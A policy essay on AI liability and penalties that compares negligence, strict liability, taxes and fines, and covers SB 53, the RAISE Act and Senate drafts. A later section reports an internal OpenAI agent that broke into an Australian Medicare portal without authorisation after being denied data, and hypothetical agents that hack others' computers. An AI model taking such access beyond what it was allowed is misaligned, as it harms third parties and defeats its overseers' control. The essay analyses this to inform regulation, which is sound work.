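Shavell expected most dangers to need a mixture of liability and rules set in advance, like the one used for driving. No regulator can write a rule for every situation a driver can see, such as a child near the kerb on a wet road, so the law relies heavily on making drivers pay for the harm they do. But some drivers couldn't pay for a death, and officials know as well as any driver that alcohol causes crashes, so governments add speed limits and drink-driving laws.

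Nuclear power is the best case for rules. Weil, who generally prefers liability, agrees that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe and that nuclear power has been much safer than coal or gas. But Weil also thinks the US rules almost entirely stifled the industry after Congress strengthened them in 1974. High building costs and cheap gas probably contributed too. Still, rules can be far too strict even when a danger suits them on all four tests.

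Liability is also expensive to run. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that only about half of the money paid out in US tort cases (lawsuits over injuries and other wrongs) reaches the victims, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. The federal scheme for people injured by vaccines, which replaces most lawsuits with an administrative claim, delivers about 85%. Getting $1 to a victim therefore costs about $2 through the courts and $1.18 through the scheme. The courts' higher cost is a serious weakness if the aim is compensation, but it matters less for deterrence, because the firm loses the full $2 wherever the money goes.

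### Taxing a harm or suing over it

Carbon emissions suit a tax because the government can measure them and put a price on each ton. Suppose one more ton of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm. A power company that pays a tax of $100 a ton will make every cut in emissions that costs less than $100 a ton and skip the cuts that cost more. The government doesn't need to know which cuts those are, as it would to write a rule. It only has to measure the fuel the company burns, so it doesn't matter that climate damage is hard to trace to its source.

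Weil argues that AI is the reverse case. Nobody can directly measure the risk of an AI system, but its victims will more often be able to identify the system that harmed them. A tax would have to be based on something measurable, such as computing power or the number of users, and would charge careful and careless developers the same.

Suppose that releasing a system causes $100 million of expected harm, and that $20 million of safeguards would reduce this to $30 million. A flat tax of $100 million per release gives the developer no financial reason to add the safeguards, because the tax is the same with or without them. If the developer must instead pay for the harm, spending $20 million on safeguards lowers its expected damages by $70 million. A tax that fell when developers added safeguards would also work, but the tax office would have to know how much each safeguard lowers the risk.

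The argument against an AI tax seems right to me, but the argument for liability depends on how many victims can sue. If successful suits cover only a fifth of the harm, the safeguards save the developer $14 million, so it won't spend $20 million on them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

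A tax also has an advantage over liability when the harm could bankrupt the firm. No developer can pay $1 trillion in damages after a catastrophe, but a large one can pay a tax of $100 million a year for a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of causing that much harm. But someone has to estimate that probability. In the earlier two-stage release model, even a tax based on the regulator's best estimate led optimistic developers to run too large a test.

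### Whether liability should be the centrepiece for AI

Van der Merwe and colleagues see liability as a supplement to regulation. When they wrote, the United States had almost no rules for frontier developers, but negligence law already applied to those developers, so lawsuits could fill the gap until proper regulation arrived. After that, lawsuits would still give developers a reason to obey the rules and sometimes to exceed them. Courts in 50 states are also harder for an industry to capture than one agency. Even so, Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one.

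Weil wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply, and relies mainly on the knowledge test. Developers understand their systems better than any agency does. An agency can make every firm adopt a well-established precaution, but a firm that expects to pay for harm would probably adopt that one anyway. Beyond the obvious cases, the agency has to guess, and some of its rules will be too strict and others too lax. It also has no good way of making firms look for precautions that nobody has invented yet. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for them. (Weil accepts that this requires strict liability, since negligence asks only for reasonable care.)

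Supporters of regulation respond that cases can take years or even decades, and that most settle without a ruling that would guide other firms. They add that damages can't exceed what the developer owns. Liability also depends on each developer's own estimate of the danger, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the developers who release most eagerly may be those who underestimate it most.

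Suppose five developers could each make $50 million by releasing similar systems, and each release would cause $100 million of expected harm. Their estimates of the harm are $40 million, $70 million, $100 million, $130 million and $160 million, so on average they are right. Four hold back because they think the harm would exceed the $50 million gain, but the one that estimates $40 million goes ahead. With more developers, at least one is more likely to be badly wrong. A rule that makes all five run the same tests applies whatever they believe about the harm.

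Weil's remedy is to make developers buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also has to be convinced to take on the risk. This helps only if insurers can judge that risk. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think insurers can do this for crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent, but not for most harms from general-purpose AI. Weil's response to the slowness of courts is that legislatures should write the liability rules early, because the expectation of having to pay is what changes a firm's behaviour.

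In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that lawsuits can't solve some problems. Safety research helps every developer, including those that didn't pay for it, so firms will do too little of it without prizes or subsidies. Nobody is likely to win damages for election interference. A developer abroad with no assets in the victim's country can ignore a judgment, and officials who use AI respond more to politics than to damages. If one developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading firm then hurries out a dangerous system, no court will hold the developer that published them responsible.

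The two sides differ less than "centrepiece" and "gap-filler" suggest, since both want some liability and some rules. They still disagree about whether a regulator can write useful rules now. Weil says no rulebook could ensure the safety of very capable AI, short of a ban above some level of capability, because nobody knows how to make such systems safe. That is a strong objection to a rule that prescribes particular safeguards. But a rule can be worth its cost without ensuring safety, and a regulator can require developers to look for dangers and report them without knowing in advance what they will find.

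### How the threat of lawsuits discourages investigation

Ramakrishnan argues that developers have a reason not to search their own systems for dangers, because searching creates evidence. A written finding helps victims prove that the system caused their injury. It also shows that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. But the developer can also use the search as proof of reasonable care.

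Suppose there is a 20% chance that a health chatbot has a flaw that will do $50 million of harm. The developer can find out whether the flaw exists for $1 million. If it does, a $5 million repair will reduce the harm to $20 million. Investigating and repairing any flaw lowers the expected cost to society from $10 million to $6 million. The table shows what the developer itself expects to pay, including the investigation and any repair.

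| Situation | Developer doesn't investigate | Developer investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Victims win 40% of their claims either way | $4.0 million | $3.6 million |
| The developer's records raise this to 90% | $4.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Records raise it from 40% to 90%, but courts double damages if the developer failed to investigate | $8.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Courts double damages, but victims win only 25% of claims when there are no records | $5.0 million | $5.6 million |

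If the records make no difference in court, the developer investigates. If they help the victims, it is better off not knowing.

The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a system. A developer that gives customers access through its own servers can keep logs of what they did, but if it publishes the weights, it has no logs, and the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to show which system the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that requiring victims to prove causation therefore rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind of release.

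Other industries have this problem too, but US regulators can order tests of chemicals, and car makers face official investigations. Frontier developers face much less scrutiny of this kind, and society depends on them to discover dangers that nobody yet understands.

Most of the evidence comes from other fields. Schwarcz and Wolff describe what happened in cybersecurity, where for years most organisations had to report only breaches of personal data and kept quiet about other attacks, partly for fear of lawsuits. Lawyers who oversaw investigations of attacks sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came out in court. Insurers therefore never learned which safeguards worked.

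The first AI cases give companies reasons both to test for risks and to avoid recording them. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI rushed out the chatbot he had used despite objections from some of its safety researchers. Other companies may respond by discouraging staff from putting objections in writing. But OpenAI's defence is that it tested the system thoroughly before release, and only a company that has run tests can use that defence. I suspect lawsuits encourage companies to test for familiar problems but discourage open-ended searches for new ones.

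Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could change the incentive by making a developer that loses a case pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring such experts. A developer could also owe extra for leaving out a precaution that a comparable rival used. Van der Merwe and colleagues had earlier proposed a gentler fix, in which the law would treat an investigation as evidence of care.

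Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough, because liability by its nature makes evidence of harm costly to the developer. The last row of the table gives one reason to agree. Extra damages are due only when a victim wins, and victims win less often when nobody has investigated. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and give officials or independent experts the power to check the developers' work before anyone is harmed.

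This is a change from September 2024, when he argued in a *Wall Street Journal* article that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says that they are emerging. The case for a duty to investigate looks stronger to me than the case for detailed safety rules, because officials can enforce the duty without knowing the right precautions. They would still need enough expertise to recognise a superficial investigation.

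### Combining liability with rules

Courts already combine liability with rules set in advance. A firm will usually find it hard to deny negligence if it has broken a safety rule. It can offer compliance as evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that it should have done more.

Legislatures can go further and make compliance a complete defence. Firms then know what they have to do and don't pay for both compliance and lawsuits. Ball notes that many US states have adopted defences for companies that met federal standards. But a complete defence removes the firm's reason to do better than the rule. Suppose a regulator requires the drone company from the first section to run flight tests, and someone then invents a $50,000 sensor that would prevent $150,000 of crash damage. The company would buy the sensor if it had to pay for crashes, but with a complete defence it can wait until the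 regulator changes the rule, which may take years. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that such a defence would freeze AI safety practices while the field is still learning.

Ball proposes a voluntary version with private regulators:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety and security standards.
2. A developer may choose one of them, which certifies it and audits it every year.
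3. In return, victims can't sue the developer over harm that other people do by misusing its systems.
4. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
5. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that neglects its duties, and all the developers it certified then lose their protection.

The protection covers only misuse, so victims could still sue if a system escaped from a test and began defrauding people. Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. Nobody can sue the phone company over a fraudster's call, and Ball thinks a company that sells something as general as intelligence can't be responsible for everything people do with it. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and the US developer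 Anthropic. An injured American would find Anthropic the easiest of the three companies to sue, even if it contributed little to the harm.

AI developers can do more to prevent misuse than phone companies can, which weakens the comparison with telephones. A phone company can't do much about fraud without listening to calls, but an AI developer can train a system to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for misuse. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Under the Hand formula, a firm that could have prevented a harm cheaply should pay for failing to do so.

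Certification clearly disadvantages victims. If a certified developer is careless but not grossly negligent, and a criminal uses its system to empty someone's bank account, the victim can recover only from the criminal. Developers may also choose the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when a body loses its licence, all the developers it certified lose their protection. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence, because doing so would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong.

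A California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar shield for developers that met third-party standards. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that auditors to check compliance with state AI laws are scarce, and that firms may produce paperwork instead of improving safety.

### From SB 1047 to the Senate draft

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophic harm, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that didn't. It would also have set rules in advance, including requirements for a written safety plan and yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky.

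A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which is now in force. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of this size. Schwarcz and Wolff quote Wiener as saying that SB 1047 was more about liability and SB 53 is more about transparency. They approve of the change, because governments and insurers will learn from incident reports which safeguards work. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

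SB 53 partly addresses the problem that Ramakrishnan describes, since it requires developers to report serious incidents. But developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that would rather not know about a danger can commit to shallow tests. The $1 million limit applies to the state's penalties, and victims can still sue for the full harm under ordinary negligence law.

Congress has considered going further. In September, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that senators were discussing a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge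 the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. An official could then examine whether the developer was taking reasonable care, the central question in a negligence case, before anyone was harmed. Even a company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe would have to provide this proof.

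The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so Cruz will lose the chair.

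The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and its effect on liability depends on how broad the override is. A narrow one might remove only statutes such as SB 53, but because US tort law is mostly state law, a broad one could also end negligence suits against developers, leaving only the federal duty of care. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for only three years. In October a House Democrat took the opposite approach and proposed a bill to make it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

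## Setting the size of a penalty

A safety rule changes what a firm does only if breaking it costs more, on average, than obeying it. The average cost of breaking the rule depends on the size of the penalty and the chance that the firm has to pay it.

### Harm divided by the chance of paying

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own. Suppose an agent will break into another company's computers once a year and do $2 million of damage unless its developer spends $1.2 million on extra controls. Investigators trace one in four break-ins to the developer. If the penalty equals the harm, the developer expects to pay 25% of $2 million, or $500,000 a year, so it doesn't buy the controls. If the penalty is $8 million, the developer expects to pay $2 million a year, so it buys them.

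If H is the harm and p is the chance that the offender has to pay, the penalty should generally be H/p. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, credit the formula to Bentham and much of its modern prominence to Becker. They would also add the state's cost of imposing the fine, since the offence caused that cost too.

A legal cap can hold the penalty below the amount the formula requires. If the cap is $1 million, the developer expects to pay at most $250,000 and won't buy controls that cost more than that. Better detection can't solve this, because even a developer that was certain to be penalized would pay for only half the harm it caused. With a cap of $4 million, the penalty could deter enough if investigators doubled their success rate to 50%. In general, a penalty capped at C can deter enough only if p is at least H/C.

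In this simple model, deterrence depends only on the penalty multiplied by its probability, so a government could save money by investigating very few firms and imposing enormous fines. This would work poorly for AI because few firms can pay a hundred times the harm they do, and an agency that rarely investigates learns little about how systems fail. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that raising the chance of conviction deters more crime than raising the punishment.

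### Punitive damages

The multiplier can also guide courts. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the break-in example, compensatory damages are $2 million, and punitive damages of $6 million would bring the total to the required $8 million. If everyone can see who caused the harm, as when an oil rig explodes, by this reasoning courts should award no punitive damages, however badly the company behaved.

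US courts, however, generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards should exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages. If punitive damages are nine times the harm, the injurer owes ten times the harm in total, so its expected payment covers the harm only if it has at least a 10% chance of paying. A developer that was merely careless will usually pay no punitive damages, even if its victims seldom discover that AI was involved.

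### Higher penalties for worse violations

If every violation carries the same penalty, a firm that has already broken a rule loses nothing by doing something worse. Penalties that rise with the severity of the violation discourage the firm from going further, an effect economists call "marginal deterrence".

Suppose a developer has missed the deadline for reporting an incident. If it reports late, it will certainly pay a fine of $1 million. If it hides the incident, it has a 25% chance of paying the same fine, so hiding is cheaper, at $250,000 on average. The fine for hiding would have to exceed $4 million for the developer to prefer reporting late. The regulator could instead cut the fine for lateness to less than $250,000, but then more firms would miss the deadline. When the cap on fines is low, reducing the fine for the lesser violation is often the only way to create a gap between the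 two penalties.

### Pricing harm or forbidding conduct

A penalty of H/p works like a price. The developer buys the controls if they cost $1.2 million, but would rather pay the penalties for break-ins if they cost $3 million. That is the right result if the aim is to minimise total costs, and it is how a carbon tax works. Few people would want to treat lying to a safety regulator the same way. Polinsky and Shavell note that if society gives no weight to what offenders gain, it should aim for much greater, possibly complete, deterrence. For complete deterrence, the penalty has to exceed G/p, where G is the most a firm could gain by breaking the rule.

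Taking away the gain isn't enough to deter offenders if some of them escape. A developer that skips a required three-month test might earn an extra $300 million by releasing its system early. If the regulator has a 60% chance of finding out and takes back only the $300 million, the developer still comes out $120 million ahead on average. The penalty has to exceed $500 million for the developer to lose money on average by skipping the test.

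Basing the penalty on the gain makes sense here because nobody can say how much harm the missing test will cause, while the developer's accounts show roughly what the early release earned. Much of the $300 million may be business taken from a rival that did run its tests, which would not be a gain to society. But a regulator who slightly underestimates the gain will set a penalty that is too low to deter. When the harm is measurable and much larger than the gain, a penalty based on harm leaves more room for error.

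Australia's privacy law combines these approaches. For a serious breach, a court can fine a company up to A$50 million or three times the benefit it obtained, whichever is greater. If the court can't determine the benefit, it replaces the second figure with 30% of the company's turnover during the breach. A fine of three times the benefit is enough to deter a company if the chance of paying it is above one in three.

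A penalty can sometimes be much smaller than H/p. *Deterrence and Damages* argues that the multiplier is almost never necessary, and that some of the alternatives could be less than the harm itself. In the earlier example, the drone company adds $600,000 a year to expected crash damage by skipping its $200,000 flight tests. If inspectors notice half the time, the multiplier gives a fine of $1.2 million, but any fine above $400,000 makes testing cheaper than skipping the tests. The smaller fine is safe only if the regulator already knows that the tests are worth requiring.

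### What the legal maximums amount to

Schwarcz and Wolff point out that California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. The EU's AI Act sets most of its limits at a percentage of a company's worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

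In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. The table shows how long the company would take to earn each maximum penalty at that rate.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
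| EU AI Act, duties of general-purpose model developers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 11 days |
| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | 7% of turnover or €35 million | 26 days |

Revenue is only a rough guide to whether a fine deters, because a company weighs the fine against what it gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a report saves only $50,000 of staff time, a $1 million fine may be enough to deter a company of any size. But breaking a rule is often worth more to a large company. At Anthropic's rate of revenue, a violation that raised revenue by 1% for one day would bring in $1.8 million. A percentage cap allows for this because it grows with the company.

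The EU calculates its percentage caps from turnover in the previous financial year, so the cap lags behind the current revenue of a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If a company earned that much every quarter, 3% of its annual turnover would be $168 million. At Anthropic's 2026 rate, 3% would be about $2 billion.

### When the firm holds the evidence

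The formula treats the chance of paying as fixed, but a developer can affect it, because the records of what an agent did are usually on the developer's own computers.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then, on 19 June 2026, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information.

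Kobie (2026) reports the government's anger at the delay in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have responded better. The government was also slow. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tips, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

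The email came 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI documented the incident. A fine for failing to report known incidents might have shortened those 29 days. It would have done little about the first 54 if nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed the breach, and it could discourage companies from looking for breaches, as Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits do. A duty to search the records regularly would address those first 54 days. The delay mattered because the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and an attacker could have found it too.

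Polinsky and Shavell suggest a lower fine for firms that report their own violations. A firm with a 10% chance of paying a $1,000 fine faces an expected fine of $100, so it will report itself if that reduces the fine to $99, and deterrence hardly changes. In the break-in example, the developer would pay just under $2 million if it came forward and $8 million if investigators found out first. The lower fine encourages reporting only if reporting doesn't bring other large costs. If the report would also lead victims to bring $5 million of lawsuits they otherwise wouldn't, the developer will probably keep quiet.

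Australia plans to require companies to report AI breaches and to create a new regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't notify the government rapidly or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The checks may matter more than the penalties, since they can reveal problems that a company has missed or hidden. Employees who report concealment also raise the chance of detection, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation.

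### Penalties that are too high

Suppose an agent's work is worth $3 million a year, and its break-ins do $2 million of harm a year that no control can prevent. Society is better off if the developer keeps using the agent. A regulator who believes that investigators trace a quarter of break-ins sets the penalty at $8 million, so that the developer expects to pay $2 million. If investigators actually trace half of them, the developer expects to pay $4 million and withdraws the agent, and society loses $1 million a year. Regulators can easily make this mistake because they cannot count undiscovered break-ins.

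Courts also make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongly punishing innocent firms can weaken deterrence, because a firm that may have to pay anyway gains less by obeying the law. For example, courts might clear 20% of the guilty firms that investigators accuse and penalise 10% of the innocent ones. Breaking the law then raises an accused firm's chance of a penalty from 10% to 80%, a difference of 70 percentage points. If investigators are equally likely to accuse either kind of firm, the $8 million penalty has to rise to about $11.4 million ($8 million divided by 0.7) to deter as much as before. An innocent firm with a 25% chance of being accused each year would then expect to pay about $286,000 a year.

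When the standard is vague, such as a duty to take reasonable care, errors can also make firms too careful. A firm that doesn't know how much care a court will require can protect itself by taking more than is worthwhile. The developer of a health chatbot might make it refuse every question about doses, including questions from patients who are about to take too much. A reporting deadline is less likely to cause this over-caution, so a heavy fine for missing it is easier to defend than one for breaching a vague standard.

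High penalties can also make offenders less likely to be punished. Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that when punishment is severe, juries may convict less often and offenders may try harder to avoid detection.

### Punishing executives

Economists generally prefer fines to prison. A fine transfers money from one party to another, while prison uses up public money and years of the prisoner's life. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend prison only when the largest fine an offender can pay would deter too little.

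Prison for an employee can be justified even if the company could pay for all the harm, because the company's own punishments, such as cutting pay or dismissal, may not be enough to stop the employee from breaking the law. A chief executive might gain $50 million in shares by releasing a system before a rival does, and might have sold the shares and left by the time the company pays a fine. That executive would still face the threat of prison, which also works when the harm is larger than the company's assets. The sentence may not need to be long, since much of the stigma comes from going to prison at all.

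Serious crimes usually require proof of intent or knowledge, which is hard to establish when an AI system does something nobody ordered. A review for the Australian government suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. As Information Age describes it, the offence applies to the company, so it would not by itself send an executive to prison. The review also suggested criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulations.

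US food and drug law can hold executives criminally liable without proof that they knew they were doing wrong. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. He was liable because he had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so.

Applying that standard to AI with prison terms attached would be much harsher. Hundreds of people may contribute to a system, and its most senior executive may have had no realistic way to foresee what it did. Capable people might refuse to take responsibility for safety if a mistake could send them to prison, and a court can't give back the years a wrongly convicted person spends there. Requiring proof of knowledge protects innocent executives, but it also gives executives a reason to avoid hearing about dangers. These objections are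 much weaker for offences such as deliberately lying to a regulator or destroying an agent's logs. Executives can easily avoid these offences, and a court can judge them without deciding how safe the system should have been.

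## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

The law must settle when a firm should have to pay a penalty, as well as how much. A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing under negligence but pays for all the harm it causes under strict liability. The choice between the two rules affects a firm's precautions less than one might expect, but it greatly affects how much of the activity the firm undertakes, what victims must prove and what the public learns.

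### The same precautions under both rules

Suppose a company runs AI agents that manage customers' bills, and an agent occasionally damages a stranger's computers while searching for information. The table gives yearly figures for each agent.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm to others | Company pays under strict liability | Company pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
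| Automatic filter | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Filter and one human review | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Filter and two human reviews | $4,500 | $1,500 | $6,000 | $4,500 |

The filter with one review has the lowest total cost, $5,000, so a court that applies the Hand formula correctly will treat it as reasonable care. It is also the company's cheapest choice under either rule, costing it $5,000 under strict liability and $3,000 under negligence.

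Whatever the numbers, a company under negligence pays least by spending x* on care, the amount that minimizes x + p(x)h, the total cost of care and accidents. If it spends x*, it pays only x*. If it spends more, it pays more. If it spends less, it is liable and pays x + p(x)h, which is at least x* + p(x*)h and therefore more than x*.

The proof assumes that the company knows the risk and can pay for the harm. (The discussion of harms larger than a firm can pay for explains how insolvency changes the comparison.) It also assumes that courts make no mistakes, but negligence and strict liability are vulnerable to different mistakes.

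Suppose courts wrongly demand two reviews. Under negligence, the company does both, because that costs it $4,500 and doing only one would cost it $5,000. The second review costs $1,500 and prevents only $500 of harm. Strict liability avoids this error because courts don't set a standard of care.

Now suppose courts get the standard right but award victims only half of their losses. Under strict liability, the filter alone costs the company $3,500 and the filter with a review costs $4,000, so it drops the review. Under negligence, it keeps the review, because the filter and review together cost $3,000 and dropping the review would raise that to $3,500. Strict liability is therefore safer when courts can measure harm better than they can judge care, as with a hacked company's repair bills, while negligence is safer when the precaution is obvious but the loss is hard to value.

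### How much of the activity to allow

The company also decides how many agents to run and what to use them for. Suppose that, before paying for safeguards, it earns $20,000 a year from an agent on a large customer's account but only $4,000 from one on a small customer's account. Even with reasonable care, each agent costs society $5,000 a year in safeguards and harm, so only the agents on large accounts are worth running.

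Under strict liability, the company pays the full $5,000 and gives up the small accounts. Under negligence, it pays only for the safeguards, so it makes $1,000 on each small account and keeps them all. Each small account leaves society $1,000 worse off, so 10,000 of them would waste $10 million a year. Shavell's 1980 comparison of the two rules made this the main economic argument for strict liability.

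A court could in theory rule that running an agent for so little benefit is negligent, but courts seldom examine such choices. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour endangers more pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury decide whether the view was worth the risk.

Strict liability gives victims a weaker incentive than negligence does to prevent harm. A computer owner who expects full compensation, for example, has less reason to install security updates. Courts can reduce the damages awarded to careless victims, as Hand did with the barge owner. That encourages victims to take care but gives them no reason to avoid a risky activity altogether.

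Weil thinks negligence fails most badly for frontier AI. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that a negligence case depends on finding a precaution the developer should have taken. Some models may do harm through behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. If the developer had used every known safeguard, there would be no such precaution to find, and Weil writes that in these cases "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

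Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they can't avoid creating a substantial risk. The club won because balls so rarely left the ground. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. A developer that admitted to releasing a model it couldn't control would risk punitive damages.

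Ramakrishnan is persuasive about what courts can do, but they would face a harder task than judging a missing safeguard. Suppose a model is worth $500 million to society and might do $20 billion of harm. If the chance of harm is 1%, the expected harm is $200 million, so the release is reasonable and the victims recover nothing. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the release is negligent. When a model's behaviour is unpredictable, a jury will struggle to tell these cases apart. Under strict liability it doesn't have to, although the developer still has to guess the risk before releasing the model. Ramakrishnan's answer also doesn't help with the small accounts, where no single decision looks reckless.

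### Benefits that go to other people

Strict liability leads to the right amount of activity only if the firm both receives the benefits of its activity and pays for the harm. Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that developers of general-purpose models often keep only a small part of the benefit.

One example is a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Attackers can use it to break into networks, and defenders can use it to repair the flaws first. Once such models are common, publishing the weights of another might help defenders more than attackers.

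Suppose publishing the weights would bring the developer $20 million of new business, save defenders $300 million and enable attackers to do another $100 million of harm. Society would gain a net $220 million. Under strict liability, the developer would earn $20 million and pay $100 million, so it would not publish. Under negligence, a court that counts everyone's benefits would find the release reasonable, so the developer would owe nothing and would publish. If defenders would save only $50 million, the harm would exceed the total benefit by $30 million. The release would then be negligent, and the developer would not publish under either rule.

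The same problem affects which questions a chatbot refuses. Developers can influence how freely it answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If a developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer to hurt themselves, it has a reason to make the chatbot refuse more often than is good for patients. It might also stop serving the public and sell only to businesses, because some members of the public who use chatbots are mentally ill.

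Weil replies that developers should pay for all the harm they do, and that governments should use grants, tax credits or prizes to subsidize the kinds of AI development that help others. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. Excusing developers from paying for harm also encourages innovation, but Weil considers it a badly targeted subsidy because it is worth most to the developers whose systems do the most damage.

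In the example, paying the developer $300 million for the defenders' savings would make releasing the weights profitable even under strict liability. A general research grant of the same size would not, because the developer would receive it whether or not it released them. Ramakrishnan argues that a subsidy would have to be this specific, down to the kinds of questions a model answers. He doubts that a legislature will create such a subsidy soon or that officials could run it well.

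Subsidies are better in principle, because the developer still pays for all the harm. But officials would need to estimate the $300 million that defenders save, just as a court would under negligence. Until such subsidies exist, strict liability will block some useful releases. This objection to strict liability is strongest for published weights, which anyone can use for free, and weaker for models that developers sell access to, since customers' payments already give the developer a share of the benefit.

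### Limiting strict liability to the worst dangers

One compromise is to apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. US courts already do this for some activities, including the use of explosives. Ramakrishnan sees two legal obstacles. Courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than on the people who use them. And the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, excludes any activity in common use, while dangerous AI capabilities are likely to spread.

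A legislature could override both obstacles, but it would still have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid unaided seems to qualify. The answer is less clear for a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or for one that finds flaws only in simple code. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, so judges would be weighing risks much as they do under negligence.

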